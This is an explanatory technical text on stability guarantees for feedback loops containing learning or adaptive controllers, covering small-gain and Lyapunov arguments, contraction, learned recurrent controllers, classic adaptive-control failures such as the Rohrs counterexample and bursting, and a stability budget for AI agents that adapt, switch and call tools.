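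Gain bounds and passivity are both integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on sums or integrals of squares and products of a part's inputs and outputs. A designer can list several constraints that hold for the parts, and a computer can search for a weighted combination that proves the whole system is stable. Megretski notes that a failed search does not prove the loop is unstable, because the list may just have been too short.

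### A Lyapunov function for the joint state

With explicit equations for both parts, a designer can look for a Lyapunov function. This is a function of the joint state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the two-variable example one can use

V = |k|h² + |b|x².

Substituting the update rules into V gives squared terms and a term in hx from each equation. When the feedback is negative, the hx terms cancel, and each step multiplies V by exactly 0.25 + |kb|. When the feedback is positive, they add, and each step multiplies V by at most (0.5 + √(kb))². The first factor reaches 1 at |kb| = 0.75 and the second at kb = 0.25, so V gives the exact stability limit in both cases.

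The agent's own term in V does not have to fall. With b = 1 and k = −0.6, a step from x = 1, h = 0 leads to x = 0.5, h = 1. The agent's term rises from 0 to 0.6 while the environment's falls from 1 to 0.25, so V drops from 1 to 0.85. Testing each part alone would not show that the environment's decrease outweighs the agent's increase.

For more complicated loops, engineers often add together a Lyapunov function for each part. The sum falls if the decrease from each part is larger than the increase caused by connecting them. *Neural-ESO* (2026) uses this method for a controller that combines a neural network with an observer, a component that estimates quantities the sensors do not measure. Its stability conditions depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. The proof shows that the errors eventually stay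 within a fixed region, but not that they vanish.

### When do contracting parts still contract together?

Contraction concerns the distance between any two trajectories, rather than the distance from an equilibrium that a Lyapunov function measures. This makes it useful for an agent whose inputs keep changing, so that the loop never settles at one point. In *RNNs of RNNs*, Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) studied which connections between contracting recurrent networks preserve contraction. Their result covers two kinds of connection between networks that run in continuous time.

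One-way chains of contracting networks still contract. So do contracting networks joined by negative feedback in which the connection matrix from network j to network i is the negative transpose of the one from i to j, or L_ij = −L_jiᵀ. If the networks have different distance metrics, M_i and M_j, the condition becomes M_iL_ij = −L_jiᵀM_j. These feedback connections can be any strength because the cross terms cancel, as they did in V. In discrete time a squared coupling term remains, so the two-variable example still has a limit of 0.75.

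For an agent, this rule would require an environment that already contracts and connections that exactly mirror its response. The connections must also be linear. Suppose two neurons influence each other with strengths c and −c through a saturating function. With constant input, the pair settles at the same equilibrium from every starting point. Yet Kozachkov and colleagues show that for c of 2 or more, the pair does not contract under any fixed measure of distance. When only one neuron saturates, the influence weakens in only one direction, so the cross terms no longer cancel.

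One-way influences can even produce growth when their direction alternates. Suppose that on odd steps h becomes 2x and x becomes 0, while on even steps x becomes 2h and h becomes 0. Each rule alone has only zero eigenvalues and brings both variables to zero within two steps. Alternating the rules takes x from 1 to 4 after two steps and to 16 after four. Kozachkov and colleagues point out that several machine-learning papers wrongly assumed that a system whose rules vary over time is stable if it has suitable eigenvalues at every moment.

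*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that single networks contract for more weight matrices than earlier tests allowed. It uses the fact that common activation functions, which turn a neuron's total input into its output, never decrease as that input grows. The simplest case is one neuron, dx/dt = −x + φ(wx), where φ has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value. Contraction would require w between −1 and 1 if φ could also slope downwards, but if it never does, any w below 1 is enough, including strongly negative values.

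Connected networks are harder to certify. In a second paper, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), Gokhale and colleagues prove that if no network feeds its output directly into itself, the connected system can pass their matrix test only if each network passes on its own. The test therefore cannot certify an agent that stabilizes an unstable environment, even when the combined loop is stable. The paper offers a different approach for that case.

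### Separating estimation from control

Consider an environment that grows by 20 per cent per step if the agent does nothing, x′ = 1.2x + a. The agent keeps an estimate h of x and acts on the estimate:

- a = −0.9h
- h′ = 1.2h + a + 0.7(x − h)

The small-gain theorem does not apply here because the environment has no finite gain. However, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the estimation error, h − x, halves at every step. The action a cancels out because the agent's model already includes its effect. The environment then follows x′ = 0.3x − 0.9(h − x), so x decays to zero as the error fades. Since x does not affect the error in return, the eigenvalues of the composed system are 0.5 and 0.3, and it is stable.

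For linear systems, engineers call this the separation principle, because they can design the estimator and the controller separately. Gokhale and colleagues extend it to nonlinear systems under four assumptions:

- The environment would contract if the controller could see its full state.
- The controller and the environment respond to changes in their inputs by at most a fixed factor.
- The estimator contains an exact model of the environment.
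- The estimator contracts for any sequence of actions and observations.

The composed system then returns to its equilibrium exponentially from any starting state, although it need not contract. A more sensitive controller can cause a larger temporary deviation while the estimate is wrong, but it cannot make the loop unstable. Earlier nonlinear results often required the estimator to be much faster than the environment (time-scale separation), which can produce large transient peaks.

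The hardest assumption to meet is that the agent's model is exact. If the true growth factor in the example is 1.5 but the agent assumes 1.2, the action no longer cancels from the error, and one eigenvalue becomes 1.07, which makes the system unstable. Instability sets in once the true factor exceeds 1.45. Gokhale and colleagues also bound the effect of model errors, but they assume that a given error changes the estimator's update by a limited amount at every state. The effect of an error in a growth factor is proportional to the state, so it satisfies this assumption only if something else already keeps the state bounded.

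### Building a condition into a learned controller

A designer can test a network after training or restrict the training so that every network it produces passes. Testing requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The exact constant is very hard to compute, even for networks without memory. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives a small-gain test for a network in a feedback loop. The size of the test's matrix condition depends on the width of the network's last layer but not on the number of layers.

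In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) restricted the training instead. They trained recurrent networks by policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how changes in the weights would affect the reward. After each update, they moved the weights to the nearest point in a set for which a Lyapunov function of the environment and the network's memory together proves stability. The full set of stabilizing weights is not convex, so they used a smaller convex set inside it and rebuilt that set after every update.

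The method requires a known linear model of the environment. If the environment is nonlinear or uncertain, the method also requires an integral quadratic constraint on whatever the model leaves out. In simulations of six tasks, including balancing a pole and regulating a power grid's frequency, all the restricted controllers brought the system to rest. Ordinary policy gradient failed from some starting points in every task except steering a vehicle, which is stable without control. The restricted controllers also earned at least as much reward, usually after fewer updates. However, the comparison favours them because the restricted method used a model to build its first stable set, while ordinary policy gradient received no model.

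The correction after each update also takes a lot of computation, though only during training. Doubling the size of the network quadruples the number of variables in this step, and the usual solvers then take about 64 times as long.

A network needs no correction if its weights come from a formula that always gives a stable result. For a memory consisting of one number, h′ = ah + o, one can train a free number θ and set a = tanh θ, which always lies between −1 and 1. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) gives a formula of this kind for large networks. Any values of its free numbers give a contracting network whose gain stays below a limit the designer chooses. This gain applies to differences between two input signals, so it limits how far an altered observation history can move the output. Standard training methods work without further constraints, and the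 family includes every stable linear system and every ordinary feedforward network.

The chosen gain keeps the loop stable only if the rest of the loop has a low enough gain. For linear environments with a known model, Revay and colleagues also use an arrangement with a stronger guarantee. They add the network to a controller that already stabilizes the environment, and give the network only the difference between the actual observations and the model's predictions. The predictions include the effect of the network's own actions, so if the model is exact, those actions don't affect the difference. The network is then outside the loop, and the whole system is stable as long as the network is stable, whatever its gain. Like the separation principle, this guarantee no longer holds when the model is wrong.

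### A robot arm with a gain-bounded memory

*BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much stability a bound on the memory alone can provide, using a robot arm that lifts unknown loads. The arm must estimate how each load changes its movement. Its recurrent memory takes in recent joint positions, velocities and the part of the torques not accounted for by the standard robot model, and condenses them into ten numbers. A learned physical model uses these numbers to predict the required torques, and a planner recalculates the movement 50 times per second. All weights stay fixed during operation.

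The memory is a recurrent equilibrium network with a gain of at most 0.5, placed behind a filter that weakens signals above about 2 hertz. At 5 hertz the filter passes about 14 per cent of a disturbance, so the memory's long-run response is at most about 7 per cent of the disturbance, measured relative to each sensor's usual variation. The researchers compared this memory with an LSTM, a common recurrent network without such a bound, behind the same filter. On recorded robot data, the LSTM's sensitivity peaked near 5 hertz, while the bounded memory's sensitivity fell at high frequencies.

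They then ran the real arm through a 26-second task in which it picked up a 3-kilogram and a 2-kilogram dumbbell. In some runs they added oscillations of 5 and 10 hertz to the memory's torque input. The table gives root-mean-square values averaged over the seven joints.

| Controller | Position error (rad) | Velocity error (rad/s) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned model | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.82 |
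| LSTM | 0.015 | 0.071 | 2.35 |
| Bounded memory | 0.026 | 0.042 | 1.13 |
| LSTM, disturbed | 0.018 | 0.317 | 13.78 |
| Bounded memory, disturbed | 0.025 | 0.055 | 1.70 |

The disturbance made the LSTM-controlled arm shake violently and raised its acceleration to nearly six times the previous level. With the bounded memory, acceleration rose by about 50 per cent. But the LSTM kept the arm closer to its intended positions, even with the disturbance. In 600 simulated runs per controller with loads of up to 4 kilograms, the LSTM reduced the median position error to 28 per cent of its level without a learned model, and the bounded memory reduced it to 45 per cent. With loads of 5 to 8 kilograms, heavier than any in training, both reduced it to 33 per cent, and the bounded memory still gave smoother motion.

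Schulze and colleagues state that their bounds do not establish closed-loop stability. The bounds compare two observation histories while the arm follows the same motion. But in operation, a change in the memory alters the predicted torques, which alter the motion and therefore the next observations. To obtain a loop gain, the researchers would also need upper bounds for the learned physical model, the planner and the arm. For the physical model, they have only the largest sensitivity among the points they sampled, and other points could be more sensitive. A memory with a gain of 0.5 satisfies the small-gain condition only if the rest of the loop has a gain below 2. The shaking also does not prove that the LSTM's loop was unstable, because the added oscillation kept driving it.

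### What the guarantees cost and require

A tighter limit on the agent's response leaves larger errors uncorrected. In the two-variable example, a constant disturbance d moves x to 2d/(1 − 4kb). An agent that stays within the small-gain limit can reduce this error only from 2d to d. Under the circle criterion it can approach 0.56d, and under the exact limit 0.5d. Most of the extra error under the small-gain limit therefore comes from ignoring the sign of the feedback.

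Contraction also limits what an agent can remember, because the effect of each input on a contracting memory gradually fades. The memory cannot hold an early instruction indefinitely unless later observations repeat it. An agent could keep such information in a separate store that does not contract, but the proof would then have to cover that store as well.

All of the conditions require some knowledge of the environment, whether a gain, a sign, a passivity property or a full model. An upper bound on gain is hard to establish by experiment, because the environment may amplify an untested signal more than any tested one. Physical laws can supply the missing knowledge for a motor or a spring, for example by limiting the energy it can return. No comparable law limits how strongly customers or traders respond to an agent.

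The agent can be equally hard to bound. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's error as an outside disturbance and uses input-to-state stability to limit its effect. This works if the error never exceeds a fixed size. If the error grows as the system moves into unfamiliar states, the error and the state form a feedback loop. An error of up to 10 per cent of the state, fed into an environment with a gain of 12, gives a loop gain of up to 1.2, so the small-gain guarantee no longer applies.

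## Why can a controller that learns while it acts become unstable?

An adaptive controller keeps changing its settings during operation, so a stability proof must cover every setting it might reach. Engineers still use adaptive controllers when they know too little about a system in advance or when its behaviour changes, as an aircraft's does with speed and altitude. Early work was on flight control. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2018) calls this period the "brave era", when engineers flew schemes that nobody had analysed. Its disasters included the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967.

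Control engineers call the environment the plant. An indirect adaptive controller estimates the plant's parameters from its observations and computes its settings as if the estimates were true. A direct one adjusts its settings to reduce the error without estimating those parameters. In both cases, the agent state includes adjustable numbers that multiply changing signals. Mareels (1986), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, notes that although engineers build such controllers from the elements of linear control, the closed loop is fundamentally nonlinear. As a result, its stability can depend on the size of the command it receives.

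### The MIT rule

The MIT rule, which takes its name from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a direct method. It compares the plant with a reference model, which is a simulation of the desired response. Suppose an operator gives a constant command R, the controller multiplies it by an adjustable number θ, and the plant's output y follows

(s² + as + b)y = KθR,

where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. Engineers write this plant as K/(s² + as + b). Both a and b are positive, so y settles whenever θ stays fixed. The reference model's output y_m has already settled at MR, and the error is e = y − y_m.

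The controller moves θ down the gradient of the squared error. The gradient is proportional to the error times the sensitivity of y to θ, and that sensitivity is proportional to y_m. The rule is therefore

sθ = −εy_m e,

where ε, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning.

Multiplying the plant's equation by s and substituting the rule gives s(s² + as + b)y = −εKMR²e. Since y and e differ only by a constant, e can replace y on the left. A disturbance that grows or shrinks exponentially at rate s must then satisfy

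s³ + as² + bs + εKMR² = 0.

At the limit of stability, two roots are purely imaginary, s = ±iω. The imaginary part of the equation gives ω² = b and the real part gives εKMR² = aω². The loop is therefore unstable when εKMR² exceeds ab.

With a = 2, b = 1, K = M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is R² = 20, or R ≈ 4.5. At R = 4, the error oscillates and shrinks by 26 per cent per cycle. At R = 5, it grows by 31 per cent per cycle, although the plant, the controller and the learning speed are unchanged. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes the rule's "unpredictable failure" among several instabilities that surprised the field.

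For a simpler plant, K/(s + a), the characteristic equation is s² + as + εKMR² = 0, so the loop is stable at every positive gain. An engineer who left the second lag out of the model would wrongly conclude that any command and any learning speed were safe.

The small-gain theorem does not apply here because the rule keeps a running total of y_m e, and a running total has no finite gain. For the same reason, the rule is not stable on its own. If we ran it on a recording in which the error never averaged out, θ would drift for as long as the recording lasted.

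### Why slow adaptation normally helps

In this example, a small enough ε always makes the loop stable, because the plant settles before θ changes significantly. Each correction is then based on the full effect of earlier ones. Engineers call this time-scale separation.

Slow adaptation also simplifies the analysis. In a method called averaging, one holds θ fixed, lets the plant settle, computes the average correction the rule would make, and uses that average as the rate of change of θ. In the example, the settled output is KθR/b, so θ approaches its equilibrium at a rate of εKMR²/b. With ε = 0.001 and R = 5, this rate is 0.025, compared with 0.026 from the exact equation.

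Averaging removes more equations for realistic controllers. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (1989) counts ten coupled equations for a second-order plant with four unknown parameters under a gradient rule, and twenty under least-squares estimation. Averaging reduces the ten equations to four, one for each parameter. The theorems require slow adaptation, but Åström reports that the approximation is often good even when adaptation is fast.

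### Why it can fail at any speed

Slow learning helps only if the average correction is in the right direction. Åström shows that dynamics left out of the model can reverse that direction. The plant is 16/((s + 1)(s + 16)), and the reference model is 1/(s + 1), which leaves out the faster lag. The command is a sine wave, and the controller again adjusts a single number θ, whose correct value is 1. Åström compares the MIT rule with a variant that multiplies the error by the command instead of by the model's output.

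Under the variant, the change in θ depends on the average product of the command and the plant's output. If the output lags the command by an angle φ, this average is proportional to θ cos φ. When φ is below 90 degrees, raising θ raises the average, and the rule lowers θ again. Beyond 90 degrees, cos φ is negative, so raising θ lowers the average and the rule raises θ further.

The plant's lag reaches 90 degrees at 4 radians per second. At 3.9 radians per second the variant still settles, but at θ = 21.5, and at 4.1 it has no stable equilibrium. A smaller ε slows the runaway but doesn't stop it, because ε multiplies the whole averaged correction and cannot change its sign. At the same two frequencies, the MIT rule settles at θ = 1.059 and θ = 1.066. It compares the outputs of the plant and the model, which differ in phase by only about 14 degrees.

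The ranking reverses if the model is exact. For the plant 1/(s + 1), the variant is stable at any adaptation gain, whereas the MIT rule is unstable for some combinations of gain and frequency. A designer who compared the two rules only with an exact model would choose the variant, which a small modelling error can destabilize.

### The slow-adaptation criterion

Bradley Riedle and Petar Kokotovic found a general test for when slow adaptation works. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves it for periodic signals. Let φ(t) be the list of signals that multiply the adjustable parameters, and let H be the linear system through which a parameter error affects the output error. The adaptation rule changes the parameters by −εφ times the output error. The test uses the average of the matrix φvᵀ over one period, where v is the list of signals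 obtained by passing φ through H.

For all sufficiently small ε, the loop is stable if every eigenvalue of the averaged matrix has a positive real part and unstable if any has a negative real part. The proof uses a change of variables that removes the parameters' influence on the fast signals. Over one period, the slow part then multiplies the parameter errors by the identity matrix minus ε times the integral of φvᵀ, plus a term in ε² that becomes negligible when ε is small.

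With a single parameter, the test becomes a sum over the frequencies in φ of squared amplitude times the real part of H, which is positive where H's phase shift is below 90 degrees. Suppose the command in Åström's example combines a wave of amplitude 1 at 1 radian per second with a wave of amplitude A at 8 radians per second, and the controller uses the variant rule. The real parts of H at these frequencies are 0.467 and −0.037. Slow adaptation is then stable when 0.467 exceeds 0.037A², so the fast wave's amplitude can be up to about 3.6 times the slow wave's before the sum turns negative.

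Earlier proofs required a positive real part at every frequency, a property called strict positive realness. This guarantees stability for any signals, but real plants rarely have it. Mareels points out that extra fast dynamics can destroy the property while barely changing a plant's response over the useful range of frequencies. The slow-adaptation criterion allows such dynamics if most of the signal lies at frequencies where the model is accurate.

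The criterion assumes that φ doesn't depend on the parameters. In most adaptive controllers, φ includes the plant's output, which does depend on them. Kokotovic and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to the neighbourhood of a solution along which the assumption holds. They also assume that the plant is stable when the parameters are held fixed, so the result doesn't cover a controller that must learn quickly enough to stabilise an unstable plant.

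### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, theorists had proved that a wide class of adaptive controllers was stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's order and its relative degree, which determines its phase lag at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues tested what happens when a plant has small lags and disturbances that the designer did not include, in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). Their follow-up, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), corrected errors in the original simulations.

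The designer believes the plant is 2/(s + 1), but it is really

[2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)].

The neglected factor has roots at −15 ± 2i, so its transients die out fifteen times as fast as those of the modelled part. The controller applies u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the reference signal, and adjusts the gains k_r and k_y to match the response 3/(s + 3). If the designer's model were right, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would give exactly that response. k_r starts at 1.14 and changes at the rate −re, while k_y starts at −0.65 and changes at the rate −ye.

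With fixed gains, the designer's model is stable for every k_y below 0.5, but the real plant becomes unstable if k_y falls below about −17. The simulations added only the reference signals and measurement disturbances in the table, with no further modelling errors.

| Reference | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Swings and gains grow steadily, then the loop becomes violently unstable |
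| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settles with an error, but k_y drifts until the loop is unstable |

The controlled plant delays a wave of 16.1 radians per second by half a period. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by a signal containing the same wave, adds up the product over time and multiplies the total by the signal again, so its response at that frequency grows with time. The delayed wave returns in step with the original and reinforces it, and the signals grow without bound once the loop gain exceeds 1. Rohrs and colleagues observed this instability while the gains were still well inside the region where the linearised equations were stable.

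The drift has a different cause, which a short calculation shows for r = 2. Suppose the disturbance leaves a wave of amplitude A in the measured output. The error contains the same wave, which adds A²/2 to the average of the product ye, however well the plant tracks its reference. This term always pushes k_y down. A lower k_y would reduce the steady output, so the rule raises k_r to compensate. The two gains drift in opposite directions, each at about A²/4 per second, until k_y passes the stability limit. The drift is hard to detect from the output, which stays close to its target for nearly all of that time.

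Halving the disturbance that remains in the output makes the drift four times slower but doesn't stop it, which agrees with the finding that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of that disturbance. The drifting runs took hundreds of seconds to fail. In another simulation, where the fast dynamics had less damping, a disturbance of only 0.1 caused a failure in about the same time because less drift was enough to make the system unstable.

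Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They argued that every physical plant has unmodelled fast dynamics and that no designer can remove all disturbances. Filtering the plant's output did not solve the problem, and filtering the error only moved the destabilizing wave to a lower frequency. The criterion of Kokotovic and colleagues, however, supports one kind of filtering. The same filter is applied to both signals that the rule multiplies, and it suppresses frequencies where the correction has the wrong sign. This does not contradict the finding about drift, because the criterion concerns sign reversal in a loop without disturbances.

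### The replies

Karl Johan Åström, a leading developer of adaptive control, responded first in a report, *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1983), and then in a commentary that followed the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). He did not dispute the simulations, but he attributed the instability to the reference signal. A constant reference provides only one number, the strength of the plant's response to steady inputs, but the controller adjusts two gains. In the counterexample, every pair of gains with k_r + k_y = 0.5 gives the right steady output. These pairs cannot be told apart from the data, so a disturbance can push the gains along this line until the loop becomes unstable.

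A sine wave in the reference can determine both gains. According to Åström's commentary, its frequency must be low enough for the model to hold and its amplitude large enough to outweigh disturbances. Engineers call such variation persistent excitation. If the reference cannot provide it, Åström advises adding small test signals or switching adaptation off to avoid fitting a model to bad data.

In the journal version, Rohrs and colleagues accept that sufficient excitation may overcome some of the problems, but they point out that the waves that destabilized their simulations also count as exciting by the usual measure. The excitation must be sufficient at low frequencies. They also soften their conclusion to allow adaptive control where a backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability. In the same year, Rohrs and Stein wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive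 Control* (1985) with their critic, Åström.

Industry kept using the method. Åström reports that by 1989 some adaptive systems had run for over ten years, and one manufacturer had more than 4,000 adaptively controlled dialysis systems in operation. These products relied on more prior knowledge than the stability theorems suggested. Users usually had to supply the plant's approximate time scale, and many products needed only automatic tuning, not continuous adaptation. Their success therefore does not refute the counterexample, which used a controller without these protections.

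In a later review, Anderson considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted and argues that confidence requires explaining and remedying each failure. Anderson treats the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms, and stresses that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. For example, when k_y = −20 in the Rohrs plant, the designer's model predicts a stable response with a decay rate of 41 per second, but the real loop is unstable. An adaptive controller can thus reach settings for which its own model is wrong, even if that model described the plant adequately at the start.

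### Remedies and their costs

*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) distinguishes five kinds of instability, including parameter drift and overly fast adaptation, and analyses a modified adaptation rule. Engineers now use several modifications, which solve different problems.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is smaller than a chosen threshold. If the threshold exceeds the largest error that disturbances alone can cause, the disturbances no longer produce drift. But the designer must know a bound on the disturbances, and the controller will not correct errors below the threshold even when they have other causes.

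Leakage continually pulls the parameters towards zero or another chosen value. In the counterexample with r = 2, leakage towards zero subtracts σk_y and σk_r from the rates at which the two gains change. Averaging then predicts that k_y settles near 0.25 − A²/(4σ), where A is the amplitude of the leftover wave. With A = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, this is −6, safely above −17. But without any disturbance, the leak moves k_y to 0.25. The plant still reaches the right steady output, but according to the designer's model it responds at only a sixth of the intended speed.

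Projection keeps the parameters inside a set that the designer chooses in advance. Limiting k_y to between −5 and 0 would keep it from drifting into the unstable region. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, warn that wide limits may include unstable settings, while narrow ones may give poor performance. Their alternative monitors the size of the plant's inputs and outputs and rules out settings under which these signals don't shrink enough. They reproduced the Rohrs instability and then stabilized the loop with this method, which found acceptable gains after two switches. The method needs no plant model, but at least one permitted setting must stabilize the plant, and the signals may become large before the search finds it.

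Normalisation divides the correction by a measure of the signals' size. Dividing the MIT rule's correction by 1 + y_m² changes the quantity that must stay below ab to εKMR²/(1 + M²R²). This never exceeds εK/M, so a suitable ε works for commands of every size. In the earlier example, this bound is 0.1, far below the stability limit of 2. Normalisation does not stop drift, though. All of these remedies limit how fast or how far a correction can move the parameters, but none reverses a correction that points the wrong way on average.

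### AI agents that adapt, switch and wait

An AI agent may adjust its gains, switch between control strategies, call outside tools, rearrange its own components and revise its goals. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) derive a stability condition for a loop in which all of these happen together.

Suppose first that the agent only switches between strategies. Each strategy has a Lyapunov function V that falls at a rate of at least μ while the agent uses that strategy. After a switch, we use the new strategy's function, which may be up to ν times larger than the old one at the same state. If switches are at least T seconds apart on average, these jumps contribute a growth rate of at most (ln ν)/T, and the loop is stable if this is less than μ.

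Adaptation changes V as well. If the parameters move at a speed of at most ρ and V has sensitivity L to them, the guaranteed decay rate falls to μ − Lρ. An agent that adapts faster must therefore switch less often. Delays lower the rate by a further βτ, where τ is the sum of the time spent on sensing, reasoning, retrieving information and calling tools, and β measures how strongly delay weakens the decay. The joint condition is

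μ > Lρ + L_d η + βτ + (ln ν_s)/T_s + (ln ν_c)/T_c.

Here L_d η accounts for continuous changes in the agent's goals and design. The last two terms cover switches between strategies and rearrangements of components, each with its own jump factor and average interval.

Eslami and Yu describe the condition as a shared stability budget. Their simulation uses μ = 0.609, L = 0.8, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2, with a single jump term because each switch also rearranges the controller. An adaptation speed of 0.5 uses 0.40 of the budget, a delay of 0.1 seconds uses 0.25, and a switch every 2 seconds uses 0.39. Each would pass on its own, but together they use 1.04, which exceeds the budget. An agent could therefore fail the joint test even if separate teams had approved its learning rule, switching rule and tool calls. Failing the test does not prove that the agent is unstable, because the condition is sufficient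 for stability but not necessary.

In the simulations, the agent switched between two stable linear systems. With no delay or adaptation, the condition requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches, and Eslami and Yu report the boundary they observed as both 1.2 and 1.35 seconds. Longer delays required longer intervals. In another test, the agent alternated between two ways of controlling the same plant, one using the full state and the other an estimate of it. Each worked alone, but switching between them frequently made the loop unstable.

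They then combined the mechanisms in two runs:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation speed | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Time between switches | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Delay | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| Remaining budget | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The state returned to zero in the first run and diverged in the second. This agrees with the condition but tests it only weakly. In the unstable run, adaptation and switching each exceeded the budget on its own, so the run does not show that mechanisms within the budget individually can cause instability together. The adapted parameter does not appear in the printed equation for the simulated state, so adaptation cannot have caused the divergence in that model.

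The constants are also estimates. Eslami and Yu calculate μ from the slower of the two systems, leaving out its delayed term. With that term included at zero delay, the printed matrices give a slowest decay rate of about 0.10 instead of 0.609. The numbers illustrate how the budget works, but they do not prove stability for the stable run.

Eslami and Yu propose enforcing a minimum time between switches with two thresholds, as in a thermostat. The agent switches to one strategy when a decision score rises above h and to the other when it falls below −h. If the score changes at a rate of at most m, at least 2h/m seconds must pass between switches. The designer can then choose h to meet the joint condition, as long as the state stays within a known bounded region.

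Applying the condition to a language-model agent is harder because the designer needs bounds on how fast the model changes its parameters and how strongly each change affects stability. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these bounds may be hard to establish. If separate agents control learning, switching and planning, none of them can check the condition alone, so they must share the budget or have a supervisor allocate it.

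## Why can good control leave the learner without the data it needs?

A successful controller keeps the plant's output near its target, which removes the variation an adaptive controller needs to estimate the plant's parameters. The estimates can then drift for a long time while the output stays near the target. When they reach values that make the loop unstable, the output suddenly swings away and later settles again, which engineers call bursting. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) identified bursting as a cause of poor performance in adaptive controllers.

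### A burst, step by step

Anderson's 2005 review illustrates bursting with a first-order plant,

dy/dt = −cy + bu,

where y is the output and u the control. The controller must hold y at a constant set point r, but it does not know b or c. It estimates them as b̂ and ĉ and applies

u = [(ĉ − d)y + dr]/b̂.

If the estimates were right, this would give dy/dt = −d(y − r), so errors would die out at the chosen rate d.

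Once y has settled at r, it stops changing, so bu = cy. Every pair of estimates with b̂/ĉ = b/c agrees with this observation, and the data determine only the ratio. Putting such a pair into the plant's equation gives

dy/dt = −(bd/b̂)(y − r).

The equilibrium is still at r, but the actual closed-loop pole is at −bd/b̂ instead of −d. Suppose b = c = 1 and d = 2. If both estimates have drifted to 0.5, the pole is at −4, and the loop corrects errors twice as fast as intended. If they have drifted to −0.1, the pole is at +20, and a deviation grows more than sevenfold in a tenth of a second.

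Small disturbances can move the estimates along this line because nothing pushes them back. For any pair with the right ratio, the error in the predicted rate of change is (b̂ − b)/b times dy/dt. While y is constant, this error is zero, however wrong b̂ is. When the loop becomes unstable, y changes quickly, the error becomes large, and the estimator corrects b̂. Once the loop settles, the data no longer show whether b̂ is wrong, so the estimates can drift again.

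The loop can become unstable before b̂ changes sign. At b̂ = ĉ = 0.1, the controller multiplies y by −19, and a gain that large can destabilize a plant with small lags that the model omits.

### How much variation is enough?

Let w be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which in this example are −y and u. These signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that

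∫(vᵀw)² dt ≥ α

over every window of length T and for every direction v of length 1. A direction in which the integral is zero is a combination of parameter changes that leaves the data unchanged. At a constant set point, raising b̂ and ĉ in proportion is such a combination.

The condition is hard to check in advance because w contains signals from inside the loop. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* (Boyd and Sastry, 1986) restates it for a standard class of adaptive controllers in terms of the reference signal, which the designer can choose. A constant in the reference counts as one spectral line, and a sine wave counts as two, one at its positive and one at its negative frequency. A controller with N unknown parameters finds their correct values if the reference has at least N lines. With k lines, where k is less than N, the estimates approach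 a set of dimension N − k and may keep changing within it indefinitely. For two parameters, a constant reference leaves a one-dimensional set of possible estimates, and adding a single sine wave is enough to make the estimates converge to the correct values.

This count assumes that the plant has the structure in the model and that there are no disturbances. If either assumption fails, the variation must also be strong enough. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that an arbitrarily small disturbance can mislead a wide class of estimators. Suppose the true parameters are θ* and the signals w vary in every direction but stay weak. A disturbance equal to wᵀ(θ₀ − θ*) makes the plant's output identical to that of a plant with parameters θ₀, so the estimator converges to θ₀. If w then becomes large, the prediction error can reach the size of w times the distance between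 θ₀ and θ*. A smaller disturbance needs weaker signals to make the estimate drift this far, but the worst burst of error is no smaller.

Tsakalis simulated this with a plant that adds up its input over time. For 85 time units the reference contained only small waves, and a disturbance of −5 times the output, limited to 0.5, made the plant look strongly damped. The estimates moved towards the control law u = r + 4y, which suits the apparent plant. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference rose to 1. Under that law the real plant follows dy/dt = 4y + r, so deviations grow about 55-fold per time unit until the estimator corrects itself. These bursts of growth recurred in every cycle. The disturbance was a worst case, designed to imitate a different plant, and random noise would usually take longer to do the same damage.

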